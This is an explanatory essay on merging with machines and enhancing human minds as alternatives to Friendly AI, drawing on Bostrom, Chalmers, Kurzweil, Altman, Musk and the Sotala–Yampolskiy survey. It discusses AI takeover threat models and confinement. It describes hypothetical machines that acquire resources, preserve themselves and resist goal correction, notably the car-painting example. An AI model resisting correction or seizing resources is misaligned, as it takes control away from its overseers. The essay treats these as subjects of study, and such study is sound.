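# Merging with machines and enhancing human minds as alternatives to Friendly AI

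## Friendly AI and the proposal to improve humans instead

Friendly AI is the project of building a machine of human-level or greater intelligence whose own goals are, and remain, good for humanity. A rival proposal is to raise human intelligence instead, by altering bodies or joining brains to computers, until humans can keep up with the machines or merge with them. Supporters of both approaches think machines may one day outthink people.

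### Why Friendly AI looked necessary, and why it looked hard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that performs at or above human level across most intellectual tasks, including tasks new to it. A program that only plays chess is not an AGI, however well it plays. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly exceeds the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. His definition does not specify what such a mind runs on, so an enhanced human could in principle meet it too. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a superintelligent machine as at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

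The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that superintelligence would follow soon after AGI, and Chalmers reconstructs his argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity can design a more capable machine than people can. The new machine can then design one more capable still. Chalmers allows that a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention could stop this process.

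The name Friendly AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes the design features that a benevolent mind would need. The institute's introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The institute held that such an AI must want to be friendly rather than merely obey, because no safeguards will save its builders once it stops wanting to be. In fiction, a machine often resists the rules its engineers impose, but the institute argued that a machine has no innate nature that would make it resist, because its builders create its nature. Most researchers now use the broader term alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend.

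An AI could endanger people without any malice. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2013), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagine a machine whose only final goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem. More computers and energy would help it do so, which gives it reason to acquire resources, keep itself running and improve itself. Almost any other final goal would give it the same reasons. People would be an obstacle because they need those resources to live and would fight to keep them. Advanced AI could also arrive abruptly. If hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers still lack the right software, the first program that works could run at once in enormous numbers of copies, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind.

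Muehlhauser and Bostrom think that a machine could not work out right conduct for itself, however clever it was, because skill at finding plans can serve any goal. They point out that clever and immoral humans are easy to find. Somebody therefore has to give the machine the right goals, which advocates of Friendly AI themselves found hard. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. According to the entry, no one could write that list as a single page of code, because many of the items have no short definition that separates the valuable cases from the worthless ones. It concedes that a firm proof would first need an agreed theory of what makes anything valuable.

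Even a perfect list of human values might be the wrong thing to give a machine. Muehlhauser and Bostrom observe that if the ancient Greeks had fixed their values in a machine, it could not have adopted later moral progress such as the ban on slavery. They mention a scheme in which the machine works out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser. Yudkowsky had tried to specify such a goal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which by his own account was out of date after two days.

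Mistakes in an AI's goals may also be hard to correct. *What is Friendly AI?* describes a factory machine whose fixed, ultimate goal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the machine can predict that it would paint fewer green cars if its goal were changed. That outcome is worse by its current goal, so it tries to prevent the change. In 2001 the institute proposed having the machine treat its goals as uncertain guesses at what its programmers meant, so that it would take a correction as useful information. The institute expected this to take little effort compared with building the AI. Twelve years later Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, and Bostrom wrote only that encoding human values was challenging and might be possible.

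They had no more faith in confining the machine. Confinement requires people to outwit something smarter than they are, and even if one team succeeds, a less careful team is probably close to building its own machine. These difficulties help explain the appeal of improving humans instead.

### Stephen Hawking's interview with *Focus*

The physicist Stephen Hawking presented that plan to a mass audience in September 2001, in an interview with the German newsmagazine *Focus*. He had written that a new species would one day follow humankind, and the magazine asked him whether it would more likely consist of robots with superior artificial intelligence or of genetically engineered people with superior brains.

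Hawking thought genetic engineering could improve the species by making human DNA more complex, but only slowly, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change to the genetic code, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over, and he called for urgent work on linking them directly to brains so that they would "add to human intelligence" rather than oppose it.

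On Hawking's figures, computer speed would double twelve times in 18 years, making computers about 4,000 times faster by the time the first altered child grew up. His plan therefore depends almost entirely on linking brains to computers. He hoped that joining humans and computers would prevent a contest between them, but he did not discuss what the computers' goals would be.

News organisations reversed this emphasis. AP's *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) opened with the claim that humans must improve themselves through genetic engineering if they hope to compete. The Independent also led with genetics and offered the brain link as an alternative. In The Guardian's *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (2001), Sue Mayer of the policy group Genewatch called it naive to think that genetic engineering would keep people ahead of computers. Hawking's own comparison of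 18 years with 18 months supports her view.

On 14 September, KurzweilAI.net, the website of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, published *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, in which Angelica (2001) wrote that the media had reported Hawking's comments inaccurately. Angelica attributed the errors to translation from English into German and back, and printed the original wording, which the site had obtained from Hawking. The site had an interest in the matter because Kurzweil favoured merging with machines, had already published a *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), and said that the corrected version was closer to his own thinking.

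The complaint is fairer about the emphasis than about the content. AP and The Guardian both quoted the call for a direct connection between brain and computer, and IT World Canada kept the warning about 18 years. But AP also has Hawking say that people should follow the genetic road "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones", and nothing like this appears in the text he gave to Angelica. IT World Canada paraphrased a similar thought, so *Focus* probably printed something of the kind, but it is unclear whether Hawking wrote it. He did stand by the shorter wording. *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001) records him repeating it almost word for word to the *Daily Telegraph* in October. Highfield assumed in his question that Hawking thought genetically modified humans were inevitable but did not approve of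 them, and Hawking did not object.

### Amplification and partnership before Hawking

Eight years earlier, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had told a NASA-sponsored symposium that superhuman intelligence would arrive within about thirty years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described four ways this might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users might together become superhumanly intelligent, interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the natural human intellect. He noted that all but the last depend mainly on better computer hardware.

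Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for approaches that build on human intelligence. He used it broadly, counting any improvement in how people find or communicate information as some gain over natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He thought amplification was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Most of the projects he proposed were modest, such as mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, software that artists steer, and network access away from the desk.

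He also considered connecting the brain directly to computers. A link of only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise have to pick words from menus, and a link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second if surgeons could place a huge web of electrodes precisely enough. He thought it would be far harder to add a fast channel alongside the existing senses, and suggested experiments on animal embryos in which the connection would be present while the brain formed.

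Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer, but he reported that he could not. One of his reviewers pointed out that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge himself worried that millions of years of evolution have led humans to see competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might therefore turn out kinder than an enhanced person, a possibility that Hawking's short answer did not allow for.

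The idea of a working partnership between people and computers is older still, and it was not originally meant as a defence against AI. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, compared the partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs, though he considered himself a poor sample. He thought machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, but he looked forward to an interim of perhaps 15 years of joint work, adding that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

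Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the research institute SRI, asked what becomes more intelligent in such a partnership. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) treats a trained person and that person's artefacts, language and methods as one system. To show how much the artefacts matter, he tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, larger and more tiring. He argued that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records and developed different concepts. A computer with a screen would have the opposite effect. Engelbart accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" provided it meant that the whole system became more intelligent while native human intelligence stayed the same.

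### Five things that the word "enhancement" can mean

Cognitive enhancement, strictly defined, is any intervention that raises a person's mental abilities above their normal level. Writers switch between this meaning and several related ones, and an argument that works for one kind of enhancement may fail for another.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External tool | A person uses a device through the ordinary senses and muscles | Engelbart's architect, who designs a building on a computer screen |
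| Biological enhancement | Genes, drugs or another change to the body raise mental ability | Hawking's improved DNA |
| Brain–computer interface (BCI) | A device reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both | Vinge's slow link for stroke patients |
| Merger | A human brain and machine intelligence form a lasting union and think as one system | None yet |
| Uploading | A computer runs a copy of the working structure of a brain | None yet for a human |

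People most often confuse brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) with merger. A BCI is a channel between a brain and a machine. A paralysed person who moves a cursor through an implant is using the same tool that others control with a mouse, and may think no better than before. Merger also requires a machine intelligence at the other end, and an exchange so close that the person and the machine reason together. Hawking called for BCIs and hoped for something close to merger.

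Uploading, often called whole brain emulation, replaces the biological brain entirely, whereas merging with machines keeps the living brain and genetic enhancement adds no machine part. Chalmers describes emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes, detailed enough to reproduce roughly how the original behaves, and he counts the result as artificial intelligence. An upload is thus a machine mind that starts out with a particular person's character.

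A smartphone is an external tool, even though its owner may rarely put it down. Engelbart imagined something close to one, a cheap, portable look-up device that would display a definition in under three seconds. By his reckoning, a person with a phone forms a more intelligent system than the same person without it. But the phone doesn't enhance its owner under the strict definition, because the owner's own abilities are much the same without it.

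A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve directly through an electrode array in the inner ear, so it is a BCI in the broad sense. It is a treatment rather than an enhancement because it brings hearing back towards the normal level and does not raise any ability above it. The device does not think, so a person who uses one is not merging with a machine mind.

A person who works all day with an AI assistant is the hardest case to classify. The two exchange text or speech, and either can carry on without the other, so the assistant remains an external tool however much of the reasoning it does. Under Licklider's division of labour, the pair resembles his partnership if the person sets the goals and judges the results. If the person mostly fills gaps, it resembles what he called a semi-automatic system, in which people do what engineers could not automate. In both arrangements the assistant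 keeps whatever goals its makers gave it. If it were an AGI, the person would depend on those goals being good, so the problem of Friendly AI would remain.

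## Three arguments for enhancing humans

People who would rather enhance humans than design a friendly machine have different reasons for expecting their plan to work, and they often switch between them. Some hope that enhanced humans could compete with an AGI. Others expect the machines to become part of humanity, or to descend from it, and therefore to want what people want. Others want smarter people mainly so that someone can work out how to build a safe AI. These arguments rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

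### The parity argument

The parity argument treats danger as a matter of unequal ability. Muehlhauser and Bostrom worried about a machine that people could not outwit. If people were as clever as the machine, its goals might matter much less. The argument has four premises:

1. Enhancement arrives in time, before an AGI is powerful enough to do as it likes.
2. Enhanced humans then improve as fast as AGIs do.
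3. Enhancement reaches enough people.
4. Minds of equal ability are safe from one another.

If all four are true, humans and AGIs are evenly matched, and an AGI is no threat whatever its goals. A single boost to human intelligence would not be enough, because Good's argument implies that a clever machine can keep designing cleverer ones. Enhancing a few hundred people would not be enough either, because everyone else would depend on the goodwill of both the AGI and the enhanced few, and an AGI that could copy itself would soon outnumber those few.

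The best-known supporter of this plan is Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants. He argues from how slowly people exchange information with computers, comparing typing, at about 10 bits per second, with a computer's trillion bits per second, in remarks reported by Teslarati, a news site that follows his companies. He said a fast link to the brain would help bring about a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence, and that it "maybe solves the control problem", which is the problem of keeping a very capable AI under human direction. He also expects brain–computer interfaces to become an important way of keeping up with AI, according to the Lebanese news site Lebanon24.

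Musk has kept to this reasoning. Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*, reports that Neuralink's long-term goal is a better symbiosis with AI through faster communication. On 28 April 2026 Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he helped to found. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis". The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* quotes him as saying that symbiosis could give people "an AI that is better for humanity". He had a reason to stress safety in court, since he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission to benefit mankind. Neuralink's website offers the implant to people with unmet medical needs.

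It is unclear how a faster link would solve the control problem. More bandwidth should help if people lose control because they are too slow to follow and correct what a machine is doing. But a machine may also resist correction, like the factory machine whose goal is to keep painting cars green, and a person who sends it instructions faster will only meet the same resistance sooner.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* reaches a similar plan out of pessimism about government. Its author thinks strict limits would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and suspects that humanity will accept the risks for now. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping their grasp on the world without new technologies, and believes one of these will be a faster fusion of man and machine.

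### The continuity argument

The continuity argument does not require humans to match a rival, because it denies that there will be one:

1. Every machine mind powerful enough to threaten people will be a part of a human mind or a descendant of humanity.
2. Parts and descendants of humans share human values.
3. Minds that share human values treat people well.

Kurzweil has made the fullest case for it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he accepted that AGI might bring catastrophe and doubted that any strategy could yet guarantee safe AGI. He thought the best protection was to foster good values in human society, because he expected machine intelligence to become closely integrated into that society and reflect its values.

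Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), presents merging with machines as the next stage in a history of information processing that began with atoms. DNA came to hold the information that defines an organism, and animals developed brains. Humans then made tools that store information outside the body, from papyrus to hard drives. Biology is slow compared with the newest of these tools. Kurzweil estimates that brains gained about one cubic inch of matter every 100,000 years, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. He also estimates that neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and digital technology at several billion.

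Kurzweil's remedy is to connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to layers of artificial neurons running on remote computers, which he expects to happen in the 2030s. These would allow more complex and abstract thought than people can now imagine, and AI would become "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor. He also expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt to the changes that follow. Supporters of parity need humans to improve as fast as a separate machine, but in Kurzweil's picture the machine is part of the person, so improving it improves the person too.

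He accepts that the outcome could be bad. His list of possible catastrophes includes a devastating pandemic and a chain reaction of self-replicating machines. He writes that human survival is in question if people fail to meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in *The Merge* (2017) that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore thought a merger was probably the best case for humanity, and he wanted "one team" whose members all care about one another. He thought superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain–machine interfaces were all going to happen unless humanity destroyed itself first, so stopping the technology was not an option. Humans could either find a way to merge or be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the short program that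 starts a computer's main software.

Altman used the word "merge" loosely, to cover both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. A critic in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* replies that people who become intimate with a chatbot have not merged with it, which is right on the strict definition of merger. Altman has not dropped the idea. He wrote in June 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar reported, and OpenAI led an investment in his brain–computer interface company, Merge Labs, in January 2026, according to the blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026).

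Journalists use the word just as loosely. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for *LIFE* magazine, presents Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, as someone with AI fused into his brain. Arbaugh is paralysed from the neck down, and his implant lets him move a cursor by thought, which makes it a brain–computer interface rather than a merger.

### The abler-researchers argument

Supporters of parity and continuity hope to make Friendly AI unnecessary. The abler-researchers argument keeps Friendly AI as the goal and looks for better people to achieve it:

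1. Enhancement produces abler researchers in time for them to work on the problem before AGI arrives.
2. They solve the problem of building safe AI, which other people would not have solved by then.
3. Their work helps safety more than it speeds up AGI.

The philosopher Philippe Verdoux suggested that cognitive enhancement could turn mysteries that nobody can now understand into tractable problems, and he singled out threats to human survival as one place to use it. Current plans to produce more capable researchers rest on the same hope. This approach requires much less than parity with AGI would. A small team might be enough, and its members would not have to keep up with an AGI afterwards, because a safe AGI would not be their opponent.

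The premise about speeding up AGI is easy to overlook. If AGI would otherwise arrive before safe AI, enhancement can reverse the order only by speeding up safety research more than AGI research. Suppose, for illustration, that safe AI would take 40 more years of research and AGI would take 30. If abler researchers double the pace of both, safe AI takes 20 years and AGI takes 15. The gap shrinks from ten years to five, but AGI still arrives first, as it would with any equal speed-up.

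Whether it would do so depends partly on what is holding AGI back. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the biggest obstacle was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. If he was right, abler researchers could also bring AGI nearer by finding them. Altman wrote that the most surprising thing he had learned at OpenAI was how closely AI breakthroughs follow increases in computing power. If computing power is the main constraint, a few brilliant people would do less to hasten AGI, and the argument looks stronger. It would look stronger still if those people worked only on safety, but nobody can count on that because they would be free to take any job.

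The table sets out what each argument needs.

| Premise | Parity | Continuity | Abler researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement arrives in time | Yes | Yes, if machines are to be parts of us | Yes |
| Enhanced minds keep human values and treat others well | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enhanced humans improve as fast as AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Enhancement reaches enough people | Yes | No | No |
| Minds of equal ability are safe from one another | Yes | No | No |
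| Every dangerous machine mind is a part or descendant of us | No | Yes | No |
| Enhanced people solve the safety problem | No | No | Yes |
| Their work helps safety more than it speeds up AGI | No | No | Yes |

Supporters of parity assume, though they seldom say so, that enhanced humans would still care about other people. Enhanced humans who had stopped caring would be a second danger alongside the AGI. Enhanced researchers would also need to want what other people want, because they would be choosing the goals of a very powerful machine.

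### Chalmers's four options

Chalmers sees four possibilities for humans in a world with machines more intelligent than they are. Humans might become extinct. They might live in isolation from the machines, with one group or the other in a virtual world. They might share a world with the machines but be inferior to them. Or they might integrate, which for Chalmers means becoming superintelligent themselves.

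Chalmers compares these options from the standpoint of human self-interest, which rules out extinction. Isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority may be unworkable, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and it could make human lives much less significant. He allows that inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above all else, but he would still much prefer humans to be their peers. That leaves integration, which could mean enhancing the brain or uploading it and then enhancing the upload. He thinks that people who want to match the machines in the long run will probably have to give up the biological brain altogether.

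Parity is a plan for integration because it makes humans the machines' peers. Continuity is also one if the machines become parts of human minds. If they are only humanity's descendants, continuity is hard to distinguish from extinction. Humans could die out and leave behind machines they had built, and a supporter of the argument could still call those machines humanity's children. Altman regards that outcome as the failure that merging is supposed to prevent.

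Not everyone favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Roytburg reports Musk's testimony that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" in 2015 for doing so. Roytburg gives only Musk's side of the conversation, but the view Musk attributes to Page is coherent. Chalmers himself thinks the moral comparison between enhancing humans and creating an objectively better species could go either way, even though self-interest favours enhancement.

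The abler-researchers argument fits best with a benign form of inferiority. A few enhanced people would build a friendly AGI, and everyone else would live alongside a far more capable machine. Integration might come later, since Chalmers points out that the machines could be designed to value human enhancement, but it would then depend on Friendly AI having already succeeded. Altman's choice between merging and fading away omits benign inferiority, the outcome that supporters of Friendly AI hope for.

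### Equal rivals can still fight

Minds of equal ability may not be safe from one another, since states of similar strength have often gone to war. The two alliances that fought the First World War were closely matched, which made the war long but didn't prevent it. Equal strength makes victory harder, but it doesn't remove the reason for fighting. Altman's reason for wanting a merger, that two species may want the same thing, is therefore also an objection to parity without one, because equal ability wouldn't change what they want. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's machine, which is trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis, would have just as much use for the world's computers and energy if the minds around it were as intelligent as it is.

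Equality may also be unstable when two sides are both improving quickly. A side that expects to fall behind has a reason to attack while it still has a chance of winning. Neither side can be sure how fast the other is improving, so one might attack merely because it fears falling behind.

Supporters of parity can answer that the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about nearly everything during the Cold War, but avoided open war with each other for four decades because each could destroy the other. Large societies are a better example. Every one contains people who are as clever as their neighbours and wish them harm, but it survives because no one person can overpower all the others, who enforce laws.

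That answer also helps with a dispute Chalmers describes. The economist Robin Hanson argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers objected that an AI much more powerful than humans, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws. Its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. His objection depends on a large difference in power. If enhancement removed it, an AGI living among billions of equally able people would have good reason to obey the law.

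I find this convincing only for a weaker premise, that equal minds are safer from one another than unequal minds are, for as long as they stay equal. Deterrence also requires each side to have something to lose, and an AGI with copies in many places would have less to fear from an attack than a person does. Two minds can also be equal in one respect and far apart in another. A machine that reasons no better than a person but a thousand times faster has almost three years to plan for each of the person's days.

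The AGI's goals still matter under parity, because they determine how often it has a reason to test the balance of power. With the weaker premise, the argument depends mostly on the claim that enhanced humans could keep pace.

### Descendants can want something else

The continuity argument fails most clearly when descent means only that humans built the machine, because humans would also have built a machine that cares only about the Riemann hypothesis. Children tend to share some of their parents' values because they inherit human brains and grow up among people. A machine has neither advantage unless someone provides a substitute. Altman wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants, but whoever designs a descendant has to decide what it will want, which is the problem of Friendly AI.

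Altman's own experience is a good counterexample, because the algorithms behind his social media feeds did not serve his interests even though people built them and he was in constant contact with them. He counted these feeds as part of the merger that had already begun. The algorithms optimise for what their creators tell them to, in ways that no human could work out. Altman found them very hard to resist. He became extremely addicted to the internet until he made an effort to stop, and he noticed that he was angry and unhappy more often.

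Merging more closely with machines would not remove the difficulty. Kurzweil expects that by the time people connect their brains to remote computers, the nonbiological part of their minds will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. If the nonbiological part had its own goals, the human would be a small part of a mind whose goals differed from theirs.

The best reply is that building a machine is different from becoming one. Chalmers uses the term "human-based AI" for systems that begin as enhanced or emulated humans, and he thinks they would probably keep the basic values of the person they came from. They would also inherit human faults, but at least people understand those well. He therefore makes human-based AI, "if possible", the first of his maxims for handling the arrival of superintelligence.

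Supporters of merger can also argue that a small part of a mind can direct a much larger part. The human neocortex does most of the brain's complex reasoning, but much of that reasoning serves hunger, fear and attachment, which depend heavily on older and smaller structures. Extra layers of artificial neurons might serve the same drives, as long as they had no drives of their own.

This reply keeps the premise about values but gives up most of the premise about descent. It covers only minds that start out human, while the argument has to cover every dangerous machine. Chalmers thinks it entirely possible that research on other kinds of AI will succeed first, and probably unrealistic to deter it. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn a good deal about what people value from enormous amounts of human writing, so they might look like a middle case. But they could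 have this knowledge without sharing the values, as a confidence trickster does when he uses it against his victims.

Even a machine that shared human values might treat people badly. Chalmers distinguishes between an AI that wants human values fulfilled and an AI that simply values the same things humans do. The latter might compete with people for those things. His example is self-preservation, a basic value that uploads would inherit from humans and that might lead them to care more about uploads than other people do. Altman describes the same problem when he warns about two species that both want dominance. His "one team" would have to care about its members as well as want the same things.

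One argument for optimism relies on intelligence rather than descent. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral, so if intelligence brings rationality with it, a superintelligence should be benign. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously, but it gives little support to arguments that rely on continuity. A sufficiently intelligent descendant might examine its inherited values and reject them as irrational. Its good conduct would come from its intelligence, and a machine with no human ancestry could behave just as well. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's opposing view, that a mind can have any values however intelligent and rational it is, but he is not certain of it.

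## How the risk surveys of 2012 to 2014 classified and judged these proposals

By 2012 researchers had published so many ideas for dealing with dangerous AGI that some began to sort them into classes. Over the next two years, three works classified human enhancement in three different ways. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called it an indirect solution. He and Kaj Sotala then called it a societal proposal, and Nick Bostrom treated it as a way to give a superintelligence good motives. Both surveys were favorable toward enhancement, though neither presented it as free of danger, and the longer one concluded that uploading was probably not enough.

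### Yampolskiy's five categories

Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, begins with a machine that takes orders too literally. If its builders tell it to "make all people happy", it might kill everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy, or it might surgically give everyone a permanent smile. Any human would understand what the builders meant. The paradox in the title is that people fear a superintelligent machine because it might lack common sense.

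He sorts the proposed remedies into five categories and asks whether people could carry each one out and whether it would then work. Friendly AI is in the category called "self-monitoring", along with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Joining the machines is the last of nine varied approaches in the category called "indirect solutions". The others include the hope that machines will want humans as pets and the view that humanity should let machines replace it.

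Yampolskiy describes three ways of joining people with machines. Kurzweil would upload people, which would give them a computer's speed and memory. Kevin Warwick, an advocate of cyborgs, would keep the body and add brain implants, new senses and a wireless link to the internet and to other cyborgs. Peter Turney would connect the superintelligence directly to a human brain. Turney argued that if the link were strong enough, brain and computer would be one entity, and it would make no sense to ask which controlled the other. But a strong link could let either influence the other, so the person's wishes might not survive in the joint mind.

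| Proposal | Could people carry it out? | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI research or faster processors | Very unlikely | For a short time at best |
| Confine the machine | Only with extreme difficulty | It might buy a little time |
| Bring machines into human society | Easily | Doubtful, as machines would find the loopholes |
| Give machines explicit rules | Easily | Unlikely |
| Build a Friendly AI | Nobody knows how | Very likely |
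| Join the machines | Yes, especially with implants | Likely, at a possible cost to our humanity |

Joining the machines is the only proposal in the paper that Yampolskiy considers both feasible and likely to work. He cautions that it might be a "Pyrrhic victory", because people could lose their own humanity while defending humanity as a whole.

This is a more favourable judgement than he gave Friendly AI, but he supports it with only a few sentences. He argues that people would become as clever and powerful as the machines and would supply the common sense that machines lack. The point about common sense answers his own example well, since an uploaded person would know what "make all people happy" meant. However, he doesn't ask whether implants or uploads would arrive before AGI, or whether people could keep pace with the machines after catching up, and he gives no evidence that the necessary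 kind of cyborg is feasible. He also thought that the search for a solution was only beginning and that nobody should rely on a single idea.

### Enhancement as a societal proposal

Yampolskiy then worked with Sotala on a much longer survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published it as a report in 2013, and the physics journal *Physica Scripta* put a version online in December 2014. The survey sorts the responses into three classes.

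| Class | What it changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal proposals | Society or the people in it | Do nothing, integrate AGIs into society, regulate research, enhance human capabilities, give up the technology |
| External constraints | The AGI's surroundings | Confine the AGI, or have other AGIs watch it |
| Internal constraints | The AGI itself | Build an AGI that only answers questions, one that learns human values, or one modelled on the human mind |

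Friendly AI falls under internal constraints. A diagram near the end of the article groups external and internal constraints together as "AGI design proposals", so the main division is between proposals that change the AGI's design and those that change something else. Enhancement counts as societal because it does not change the AGI's design.

Sotala and Yampolskiy count a proposal as a full solution only if it makes nearly all AGIs safe or stops the others from doing serious harm. A team that built a perfectly friendly AGI would not meet this standard if another team could still release a dangerous one. Enhancement doesn't make any AGI safe, so it could meet the standard only by making people powerful enough to stop the unsafe ones.

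Their discussion of enhancement opens with the parity argument and then reports a wide range of views on how people might match the machines. The neuroscientist Randal Koene challenged Friendly AI most directly. He criticised plans for safe AGI and considered uploading both more feasible and more reliable. The roboticist Hans Moravec also proposed that people could keep up by uploading, but he expected uploads to arrive after AGI and to be weaker than it unless they became radically non-human. Warwick, though enthusiastic about implants, doubted for similar reasons that uploading would be much use. C. Maxwell Cade speculated in 1966 about replacing parts of the body with machinery until person and machine gradually merged.

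Enhancement could also help with Friendly AI instead of replacing it. An AGI might learn what people value by examining an uploaded brain, while the upload pointed out the AGI's mistakes. The three classes are not mutually exclusive, and according to the survey, the best response may combine several proposals.

### Why abler researchers got a cautious reception

Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Verdoux's hopes for cognitive enhancement but object that better problem solvers will also find it easier to develop dangerous technologies.

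This matters because of a principle the survey quotes elsewhere, "differential intellectual progress", which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called for in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). It means putting work that reduces risk ahead of work that increases it. For AI, the aim is to develop safe superhuman systems before anyone develops unsafe ones. The third premise of the abler-researchers argument applies the same test to enhanced people.

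Even well-intentioned people may not know which kind of progress to encourage. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of better communication networks, which could give a hostile AGI more machines to take over but could also be harder to attack. Predicting whether a smarter generation of scientists would make the world safer would be at least as hard, since nobody knows what they would discover.

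One response is to improve people's motives along with their intelligence. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that better technology gives people more power to do damage, so they also need "moral enhancement" to weaken their destructive impulses. The survey suggests that combining moral and cognitive enhancement might encourage the cooperation that dangerous technologies require. It does not say how to improve motives, and finding a reliable method would be a considerable discovery.

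### Kurzweil's two places in the survey

Sotala and Yampolskiy list Kurzweil under enhancement because he foresaw a progression from brain–computer interfaces to tiny robots in the brain and finally to full uploading. They also list him under "Foster positive values", part of the proposal to integrate AGIs into society, where they report his belief that machines will reflect the values of the society around them.

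They are much more critical of this belief. They argue that some AGIs might never adopt benevolent values, whatever their surroundings, and that people have no reliable way to instil chosen values even in other people. They point out that most cult members eventually leave, and that some researchers think therapy makes psychopaths more dangerous by improving their social skills. They conclude that integration would need strong enforcement against unsafe AGIs, and that only safe AGIs could enforce the rules once other AGIs became powerful. They would therefore rather work on safe AGI directly.

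The survey rejects the hope that a good society will produce good machines, but not Kurzweil's whole plan, although that passage alone could reasonably suggest otherwise. A footnote to its point about enforcement refers readers to proposals for humans to remain competitive with AGIs. If enhancement worked, people might be able to enforce the rules themselves, which would remove one of the main objections to integration.

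The survey also covers enhancement as a danger. In discussing proposals to give up technology, Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an argument by George Annas and colleagues, who wanted a ban on cloning and on genetic changes that children could inherit. Annas and colleagues argued that genetic engineering would eventually lead to war between unmodified humans and engineered "posthumans". Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that the same reasoning might apply to AGIs. This reasoning also counts against the parity argument, because a programme meant to protect people from one kind of superior mind could create another.

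### How enhancement could be promising but insufficient

In the introduction to their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy name merging with machines as one of the five most promising proposals for the medium term. For the long term, they prefer AGIs that learn human values and AGIs with human-like architectures. They also conclude that uploading by itself is "probably not a sufficient solution", since AGIs seem likely to outpace uploads eventually.

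These two judgements are consistent because a proposal can be promising without solving the whole problem. None of the other medium-term proposals would solve it either.

| Medium-term proposal | What it might do | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Help prevent an arms race | Countries may be unable to agree on rules or enforce them |
| Merging with machines | Reduce the early advantages of AGIs and buy time | It may come too late, and AGIs would probably pull ahead anyway |
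| Confinement | Control AGIs of limited intelligence | It is unsafe to rely on against a superhuman AGI |
| An AGI that only answers questions | Help a careful team build safer systems | Other teams could still build unsafe ones |
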